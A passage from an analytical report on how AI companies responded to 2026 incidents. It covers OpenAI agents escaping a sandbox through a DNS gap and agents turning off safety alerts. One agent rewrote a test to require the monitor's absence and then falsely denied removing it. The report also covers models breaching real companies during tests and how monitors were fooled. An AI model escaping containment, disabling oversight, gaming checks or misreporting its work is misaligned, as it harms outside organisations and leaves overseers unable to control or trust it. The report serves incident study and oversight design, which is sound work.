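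| Alignment training: rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour, and thresholds for intervening in a training run | Under way | Whether training penalises the behaviour, and whether it happens anyway |
| Severity triggers: a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level | In development | Whether the event gets the right rating |
| Decision rights: clear authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Planned | Whether someone with authority acts |
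| Notification within 30 minutes | A target | How long a person takes to hear of it |
| Pause if responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Expected of staff | How long the activity continues after the alert |

The two half-hour limits cover less than they appear to. The first starts when the monitoring system flags a concern, not when the agent acts. In July, agents were online for eleven days before any alert, so the half hour would not have started until after those eleven days. The second applies only to the most severe alerts. An event rated too low would not trigger the rule that would stop it, and the rating scheme was one of the unfinished parts of the plan.

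The monitoring was further along. OpenAI describes a series of detectors, starting with ones that need little computing power and inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. These pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the whole session. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in early September, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced "universal monitoring" of full sessions for its internal work on Astra and similar models, along with stricter isolation and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

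Assigning decision rights addressed a gap that the July restart had exposed. Under the plan, approving a restart needs a definite owner, just as stopping the work does.

### What a replay of July could show

OpenAI's evidence that the new monitoring works comes from a replay of the July intrusion. Based on that replay, it claims the monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. OpenAI also reports that in preliminary experiments, auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested.

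Replaying the July intrusion was a worthwhile test, because a monitor that missed it would obviously be inadequate. But passing is much weaker evidence that a monitor is good, because its designers already knew the case. An escape they have never seen is a better test, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a good monitor, able to catch most new kinds of escape, would pass the replay 99% of the time, and a poor one, tuned to the known case, would pass 90% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should be only 52% confident after a pass that the monitor is the good one. If the good monitor would catch an unseen escape 90% of the time and the poor one 20%, a pass on that test should raise the same person's confidence from 50% to 82%.

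A replay of recorded runs also can't test how agents would react to the monitor or how staff would respond to its alerts. If the test includes only runs that went wrong, a monitor that flags everything would score perfectly, even though staff would soon stop reading its alerts.

OpenAI's earlier replay, after the GitHub posting, also raises the problem of how to rate what a monitor misses. In one miss that OpenAI rated low severity, a model noticed a missing resource, connected to other running machines under its user's name, and then tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. It had no good reason to do so. The harm was small, but agents that could not find a file had started the message board in May, and the July intrusion began partly with a search for missing material in forbidden places. A rating based on damage alone would rank such a precursor near the bottom.

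### The escape of 20 September

The plan's first public test on a new case came less than four weeks after its publication. An agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using a search tool that was supposed to return only stored copies of web pages. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the tool gave irrelevant results and that the agent then tried and failed to query other search engines directly. Next, the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot.

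OpenAI's incident report dates this event to 20 September. Only that date fits the eleven days the company later counted to its restart on 1 October. Some reports give the wrong date, including a syndicated NDTV story, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which says 2 September.

Detection was much faster than in July, when the comparable delay was eleven days. The monitoring system flagged the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began looking at it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. That was well within the 30-minute target for escalation to a reviewer.

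Containment was much less successful, since the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest severity, the August rule called for a pause roughly 45 minutes after the agent got out, and the run lasted more than an hour and a half beyond that. If the alert was rated lower, the rating was wrong, because the agent had crossed the boundary that the environment existed to maintain. Staff had done worse on 19 July, when they took five and a half hours after the alert to start the shutdown, but on 20 September they had a rule to follow and a reviewer who was already looking at the case.

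Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* mentions that OpenAI had told lawmakers in a letter in early September that an automatic kill switch was in development. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, reports that the mechanism meant to stop the training run automatically did not work, so engineers had to end it by hand. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also refers to a failed kill switch. OpenAI afterwards revised its procedures for intervening, which suggests that the people involved had trouble as well as the software.

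OpenAI's review found that other agents had already reached outside services through the DNS infrastructure before this escape, and that the monitoring system had not given all of those cases the severity OpenAI expected. The company had also misread some alerts. Mediafax explains that OpenAI had treated an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that its escape attempt had failed, even though its requests had reached services outside the sandbox. A limit on internet access has failed if any request gets through, whether or not the agent benefits.

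The misread alerts were true precursors because they involved the same weakness that the agent used on 20 September. Reading any of them correctly could have led OpenAI to fix that weakness earlier. The mistake resembles the 27 June decision to let the evaluation run.

Network isolation also failed. In August OpenAI had promised two separate layers of it so that one failure would not be enough to break it, but in September a gap in one service was enough. OpenAI then put blocks at two independent levels, either of which should suffice, and restricted DNS requests to a short list of domains and record types. Either the August design had not yet reached this training environment, which would be a problem of slow implementation, or both of its layers had the same blind spot, which would be a mistake about what counts as independent.

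The result for alignment training is harder to interpret. OpenAI says the reward signal in this run correctly penalised the behaviour, unlike in earlier training, where some cheating had earned rewards, but the agent still did it. A penalty changes behaviour over many attempts, so one escape doesn't prove that the training was failing. It does mean that a correct reward cannot replace a barrier while the model is still learning. OpenAI decided to start a new run instead of resuming training of that model, which also removes whatever the model might have learned from the episode.

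### The pause, the tests and the restart

OpenAI had justified this training with a safety case, a reasoned argument that an activity is safe enough under stated assumptions. According to OpenAI, the argument rested on two assumptions: the model had no way to reach the live internet, and if it got there anyway, the monitors would notice. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect the access on 20 September, but it offered little protection because the correct alert took hours to have any effect and similar events had received low ratings.

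OpenAI stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time it published conditions for resuming. It would first confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

For the red-teaming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services. The agents used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. Much of what happened in July therefore happened again nearly three months later, after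 a major security programme, though this time it was deliberate and supervised.

OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It also barred internet access for frontier training, a broader measure than repairing one filter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports the announcement, which OpenAI made on 23 October.

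This was a far better test than a replay, because the attackers were looking for routes that nobody had described. It also led to changes in the safeguards before work restarted. But a condition that only requires red-teaming can be met whatever the red team finds. A stricter condition would require a final round of attacks, after all repairs, in which no agent escapes. Even then, OpenAI would need about 30,000 independent attempts without an escape to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would succeed, and the conclusion would apply only to agents as capable as the ones it used. Neither of the two news accounts reports such a final round, and OpenAI itself decided that its conditions had been met.

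OpenAI summarized the results carefully, saying it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. The statement does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy routes that the monitors would detect. OpenAI was therefore relying heavily on its monitoring when it restarted.

The exercise also uncovered a broken feedback loop in someone else's software. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and an attacker could have used it to run code on affected systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying fault since February, before anyone knew the fault was a security risk. But no new version came out at the time, so programs that used the released version kept the flaw for months. Brotli's maintainers published updated versions and a public record only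 after OpenAI's report.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

On 3 October, two days after the restart, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off a monitor's alerts. A researcher had asked it to turn employees' feedback from Slack into test tasks, and had told it not to send any messages there. The work stalled because the monitor could not save its findings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent at first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent handling part of the job agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The main agent then changed course and ordered them off. The monitor continued to record problems, but no person received a warning, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

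In the second case, on 6 October, a user had asked GPT-6 Astra to copy a function from existing code, and another agent had warned it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it softened this requirement to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Both agents then treated the phrase as permission to leave the monitor out. They also rewrote the test that checked for the monitor so that it required the monitor to be absent. For a feedback loop this is worse than deleting the test, because anyone who later ran it to check that the safeguard was effective would have got a pass when the safeguard was missing.

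Astra did not mention the removal in its report, and when the user asked directly, it denied having removed the monitor. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), the agent answered that it had not deleted the monitor in operation, which might have referred only to the old system. OpenAI classifies the answer as false.

OpenAI noticed both cases on the day they happened, but no system stopped either run automatically. Neither case was rated P0, the highest severity level and the only one that pages the security team immediately. Unlike most faults, a disabled monitor can hide the next one. If severity depends on what an event makes possible, turning off the alerts belongs near the top of the scale, particularly when the company has just relied on those alerts to justify restarting its most capable models. There is still some sense in a lower rating, since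 the agents were doing ordinary engineering work and had attacked nothing, and paging security staff for every faulty configuration would wear them out.

OpenAI said it had seen several earlier cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. OpenAI was still monitoring the agent but not the software it had launched. The August plan aimed to cover every workload with tools, but agents were now creating workloads too quickly for any list of known projects to stay complete.

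One corrective action was in force when OpenAI published the cases on 20 October. Auto-review, which OpenAI already required for internal use of its coding tool Codex, now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable this monitoring. It was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, so the new instructions make an existing requirement more specific. OpenAI is still developing the larger correction, which would require a safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload and automatically terminate any workload that falls short. This would catch unmonitored work regardless of which agent launched it or why, provided that automatic termination works better than it did on 20 September.

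OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for why its agents disabled their monitors, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The agents may have followed their immediate instructions too eagerly without understanding what the monitor was for, or they may have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions and training might fix the first problem but would work poorly against the second, which calls for safeguards that agents cannot change. OpenAI plans to test these explanations by running paired evaluations, letting agents continue repeatedly from the same point in a task, and examining the models' internal activity.

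Two days after that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review is therefore independent evidence that the monitoring had been weaker than it should have been, but the evidence that it has since improved comes from OpenAI. It would have been natural to ask METR and Redwood to check the fixes, since they had found the vulnerabilities.

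### Incidents that reached outsiders late

OpenAI detected the September and October events on the day they happened. Two other incidents that came to light in the same months show what happens when nobody recognises an event for weeks, or when a company knows of one and doesn't announce it.

The first took place on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents used part of it to communicate with one another. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports. They published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

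How long OpenAI had known about the incident is disputed. Reuters, which had the research first, cited two anonymous people who said the company had learned of it weeks earlier. Gizmodo thought OpenAI's response apparently acknowledged this and asked the company to confirm it, but received no reply before publication. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said it had been unable to respond to the claims because Reuters and the researchers would not show it the findings in advance.

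OpenAI's response may help explain the delay. The company wrote that it needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". A research department studies a model's behaviour, establishes how common it is and publishes when the work is ready, but people affected by an incident may need to act before the study is finished. If OpenAI's staff regarded the wiki posts mainly as interesting model behaviour, nobody had an obvious duty to announce them. That would fit the company's admission in August that such events do not always match its usual categories, though OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this explanation.

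The second incident concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an official portal and opened public and private files. The Australian authorities said the agent had reached no personal data and that the portal handles neither medical records nor individual payments. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during a review of its models' past activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September. Mediafax gives all three dates.

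The first delay, of 54 days, was a failure of detection. OpenAI therefore missed another precursor, since an agent had bypassed an outside organisation's access controls more than three weeks before other agents entered Hugging Face. Poor monitoring cannot explain the second delay, of 30 days. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what the agent had opened, but it could have sent a short first notice before then. Until that notice arrived, the Australian authorities could not use OpenAI's information to examine their own logs or close the weakness.

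| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI recognised it | When OpenAI told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | Australian government, 10 September |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July |
| Posts on DSEwiki | Before September | Disputed | Acknowledged publicly on 5 September, after outsiders had published |
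| Escape through DNS | 20 September | Within about 20 minutes | Public, within a week |
| Alerts turned off | 3 October | Same day | Public, 20 October |
| Monitor removed | 6 October | Same day | Public, 20 October |

The two slowest known notices concern events that OpenAI found by looking back or that did not interrupt its own work. OpenAI could not have kept the July breach quiet for long, because Hugging Face had already announced it. The escape of 20 September led to a company-wide pause, which would have been hard to hide. The DSEwiki and Medicare incidents created no such pressure to disclose, and a disclosure rule is most useful in cases like these.

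In early September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents, and said it was working on these issues with dozens of government agencies. It was already publishing incident reports, which it updated with new cases, and directly notifying organisations whose systems its agents had affected. The notices covered agents that had used exposed passwords, opened parts of websites meant for internal use, or got around paywalls and other restrictions.

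The notices result from an extent check, a review of past model activity that OpenAI expects to take several months. In September the company had notified dozens of organisations, and by 23 October the number had passed 100. The review keeps finding older events, so the increase does not mean that OpenAI's agents were misbehaving more often. But each organisation can start on its own fix only when its notice arrives.

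## Anthropic, Google and Meta: similar test failures at several companies

Delays in notifying other AI companies also matter, because competing developers often use the same contractors. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, tests models for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before release. In 2026, models from all four developers reached the internet from Irregular's test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. These models had an open internet connection from the start, unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach, which had to find their own way out.

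### One open connection, four developers

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated company's network and retrieve a hidden flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic had also not specified which systems Claude could attack. One exercise used an invented company name that matched a real domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company and attacked it.

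| Developer and model | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When others could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | Public, 9 September |
| Anthropic, three incidents with three other models | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the victims it could reach, 27 July; public, 30 July |
| Google, three breaches by a Gemini model | May | Late July | Victims, July; public, 18 September |
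| OpenAI, one breach | Undisclosed | 29 July | Public, 4 August |
| Meta, one breach by Muse Spark 1.1 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Public, 5 August |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the January case, and OpenAI (2026) gives the date when Irregular notified it. The May date for Google comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Irregular says it told both Google and the victims in July, according to BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test*.

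Meta has disclosed the least. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta confirmed the breach and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, but Meta gave no date for the breach or its discovery. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery noted that Meta had not confirmed this or released a full incident report. A spokesperson had promised a full report, according to Sina Finance's *The AI model under Meta hacked into a company* (2026).

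Nobody has publicly explained how the connection came to be open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to "human oversight" but says only that internet access was available unintentionally. Irregular also says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so the right setting for one exercise can be dangerous in another. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment, and apparently neither checked one against the other. Trying to open an outside web page before each run would have exposed the contradiction. This check takes seconds, so Irregular could probably fit it into the 48 to 72 hours it usually has to run thousands of simulations.

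Irregular and its clients also disagree about how much went wrong. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario and argues that the cases are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. A feedback loop needs both counts, since the number of causes determines how many fixes are needed and the number of breaches shows how much harm the delay allowed. The four developers have disclosed nine breaches, though some may have had the same victim. If one faulty setting caused them all, correcting it everywhere in January would have prevented at least the six that Anthropic and Google date to April or later.

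### How the warning travelled

There may have been no warning to pass on before July. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. A public software registry automatically removed a harmful package that Claude had uploaded, but nothing suggests that the registry knew the package came from an AI test. It remains unclear whether anyone saw an earlier sign. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked for the second time whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual outgoing traffic before 23 July. He wrote that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

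The first effective warning was OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July, eight days after its own statement, of a separate breach by its models. Google heard from Irregular at about the same time. Anthropic's report to Irregular had therefore led to warnings for at least two other clients within days. Meta has not said how it found out.

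The public learned of the incidents more slowly. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. In mid-August, Irregular wrote in its own account that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". But Google had not commented publicly, and confirmed its case only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Irregular's statement therefore gave readers good reason to think the list of affected clients was complete when at least one was missing. The account also omitted the total number of incidents, their dates and the names of the people responsible for the fixes, so outsiders could not check whether Irregular had completed the fixes.

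A second case raises the question of whether Anthropic's warning went far enough. On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began an evaluation that included Claude Mythos 5, one of the models Anthropic's search had just identified. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and both Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model took unauthorised actions outside the test. According to OpenAI, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day.

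Neither of Anthropic's posts on its response, of 30 July and 31 August, mentions a warning to AISI. AISI could have used a warning that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a similar test, though not one that Irregular's machines were online, since AISI had chosen to allow internet access. Detection was much faster at AISI than at Irregular, where the breaches went unrecognised for months, so live monitoring of network traffic is evidently possible in tests of this kind.

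Other evaluators could also check their records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic contained the problem quickly, stopping all cyber evaluations on 23 July, when it had found signs of internet access but had not yet confirmed a breach. OpenAI's responders had at least as much reason to stop a run on 27 June, but they let it continue.

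Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning as well as the evaluations.

| Paused work | What Anthropic introduced | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | A classifier that blocks escape attempts or unexpected internet use, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
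| External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Rules for outside testers | Running |
| Higher-risk training environments, paused for several weeks | A similar classifier, modified so that training does not reward evading it | Most training running; some environments awaiting manual review or a newer classifier |

The rules for outside testers address the faults in Irregular's exercises. Testers should block internet access by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before the real runs, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that each task has a solution. They should also watch runs as they happen, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.

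Anthropic's later experiments support that last rule. Its researchers replayed part of the attack by Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. With the evidence unchanged, the model acted on the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the target system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero.

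The weakness in these rules is enforcement. Anthropic says it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules, and it resumed external evaluations under them. It does not say who checks that a contractor follows them. The original failure happened because each company relied on an assumption about the other's work, and a promise to verify the configuration could fail in the same way unless Anthropic sees the results of the check.

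Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and let teams return to their previous work only after they met set criteria. The effort began in April, before the July discoveries, and most teams had met the criteria by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. One of its contractors' test environments remained open while the company invested heavily in prevention.

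Detection was the weakest part of Anthropic's loop. The January breach went unrecognised for about seven months, and the earliest of the next three breaches for about three months. Anthropic's automated reviews generally ran after the evaluations and covered only a sample of transcripts. Its July search covered 141,006 runs, of which six contained breaches. A random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events that each need a response, though it can estimate how common a behaviour is.

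The extent check was far more thorough, but only on the second attempt. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the January incident. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet begun. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, although a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

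The January transcript also contained a warning sign that nobody had seen. Claude had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and Claude tried seven more times. If the exit had worked, the run would probably have ended before Claude reached anyone else's systems. An alert on the failed attempts could also have led someone to investigate.

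In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task.

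Anthropic found no single root cause for this, but it did identify a mistake in Mythos 5's final training, which had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. Staff had suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and they found the version without them more usable. Anthropic was already concerned about flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and had been building tools to detect such behaviour since an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But by spring 2026 it was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training.

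Anthropic tested its safeguards against the incidents and published both the successes and the failures. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An older type of monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. This matters for any company that relies on reading its models' reasoning, because the error that leads a model to cause harm can also mislead the monitor.

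The models have improved but still need containment. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time. An automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so these figures are not estimates of how often they would happen in ordinary use.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave METR's team in the summer. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

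### What the companies share and what they hold back

The four developers already had a way to warn one another. In March 2025, they and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon and Microsoft, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, which includes improving their evaluations and incident plans. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements but gives no examples.

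A contractor's open connection does not clearly fall under any of the three subjects. Irregular, which knew about several clients' cases, is not among the participants the Forum names. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions the Forum in its account of how the July warning spread, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum's channel failed or nobody used it.

The Forum published its brief on 12 May, before anyone is known to have recognised these breaches. It proposes that mandatory reports to government cover narrowly defined serious events, and that companies share near misses and precursors through separate voluntary channels. The Forum also wants to bring in more AI companies and explore sharing with governments. It argues mainly that companies will say less if sharing can lead to penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for a competitor. Antitrust law also constrains sharing, because it limits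 what competitors may coordinate. Aviation uses confidential reporting schemes to address a similar fear of punishment.

Companies have good reasons to limit what they make public. On 30 July, Anthropic had not yet reached one of the victims, and a full transcript could have shown other attackers how to get in. Anthropic also withdrew claims it had made about Claude's beliefs, which supports the Forum's warning that short deadlines can produce unreliable analysis. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google explained its silence by saying that the breaches did no harm and that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had entered a real company. By then the victims knew, and Irregular was fixing its tests.

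Google has not named the Gemini model or published transcripts, so nobody outside the company can test its claim that the model stopped in all three cases. If it did, other developers would benefit from knowing why, since Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations for evaluations of the most advanced models, along with standards for testing and containment.

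Evaluators work for competing AI companies, which worry that evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In that review, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share sensitive evidence such as transcripts.

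But Irregular's other clients first needed a much simpler warning, that their test machines might be online. That warning didn't have to include any transcripts, victims' names, trade secrets or theory of the cause. Anthropic identified the breaches on a Friday and told Irregular the following Monday. Irregular often completes a round of tests in two or three days, so another client's models could have gone through a whole round that weekend with the connection still open.

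## What risk-management standards and company safety frameworks require

Published standards describe most of the process for changing safeguards after an incident. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. AI companies have also written safety frameworks, which are their own policies for identifying and limiting severe risks from their models. These frameworks deal mainly with what should happen when a model becomes more capable, rather than what should follow a failure.

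### The standards, from general to specific

The broadest text is ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for any organisation and any kind of risk. It recommends continuous monitoring and planned reviews at every stage of risk management, with clear responsibilities and recorded results. In the foreword to the current edition, ISO (2018) put new emphasis on repetition, noting that experience can lead an organisation to revise its controls at any stage. That is the principle of a feedback loop, but ISO 31000 has no procedure for responding to an individual incident. It consists of recommendations, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it.

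ISO is preparing a third edition of *Risk management*. Its project record lists the opening of a ballot on a committee draft on 7 January 2026 and the end of the comment period on 1 March. The 2018 edition applies until the new one is published.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is specific to AI, and companies can be certified against it. It covers the management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation controls its AI. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clause 10.2 sets out what must follow a nonconformity, the failure to meet a requirement. The organisation must:

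- control the problem and deal with its consequences;
- find the causes, and determine whether similar problems exist or could occur;
- take any action needed;
- review whether the action was effective;
- change the management system if necessary.

This covers five of the seven steps of the loop, including the extent check and the effectiveness check, which were missing or weak in most of the cases described so far. Clause 8.3 also requires an organisation to revise a safeguard that proves ineffective, and clause 9.3 requires top management to regularly review trends in nonconformities and the status of earlier actions.

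The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary list of outcomes. Five of them, in the part called MANAGE, concern incidents:

- 2.3: procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk;
- 2.4: the means to override or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended, with clear responsibility for doing so;
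- 4.1: monitoring after release, including users' reports, incident response and recovery;
- 4.2: measurable improvements built into updates;
- 4.3: telling affected people about incidents and errors, and documenting the response.

MANAGE 2.4 describes such mechanisms as "in place and applied". An automatic stop that fails when staff need it, as OpenAI's reportedly did on 20 September, does not meet that description. Other outcomes are worded narrowly. MANAGE 2.3 covers previously unknown risks, which would fit Grok's first unauthorised prompt edit better than its second. MANAGE 4.1 applies after release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. None of the five outcomes explicitly calls for finding a cause. A NIST comparison matches MANAGE 2.3 to clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, where a company using both documents would find the missing steps.

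NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-61 is a more detailed guide for cybersecurity incidents. Its third revision, published in 2025, follows six functions, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026) lists as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Lessons from any of these go into a category called Improvement, which feeds back into the organisation's policies and defences. The guide advises staff to pass on a lesson as soon as they have it instead of waiting for recovery to end. At OpenAI, this would have meant telling whoever ran the package server about the late-May sighting of the message board without waiting for the investigation to finish.

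The third revision of SP 800-61 assumes that someone is attacking a system, but in most of the 2026 cases the AI system was the attacker. NIST held a workshop on this problem on 14 May with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part of the update would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Grok and the Hugging Face intrusion would fall under the second part, which NIST has not committed to writing.

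On 16 October, NIST and the US government's main bodies for digital defence, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published more immediate advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices are voluntary and apply chiefly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected.

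### Where each text covers the loop

The table includes only the provisions closest to each step. Its entries for the later October practices are based on the lawyers' summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

| Step | ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI framework | SP 800-61, revision 3 | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Monitor at every stage | Monitoring (9.1); event logs (Annex A) | Monitor after release (4.1) | Detect function | Monitor the model, its software, the host and the network |
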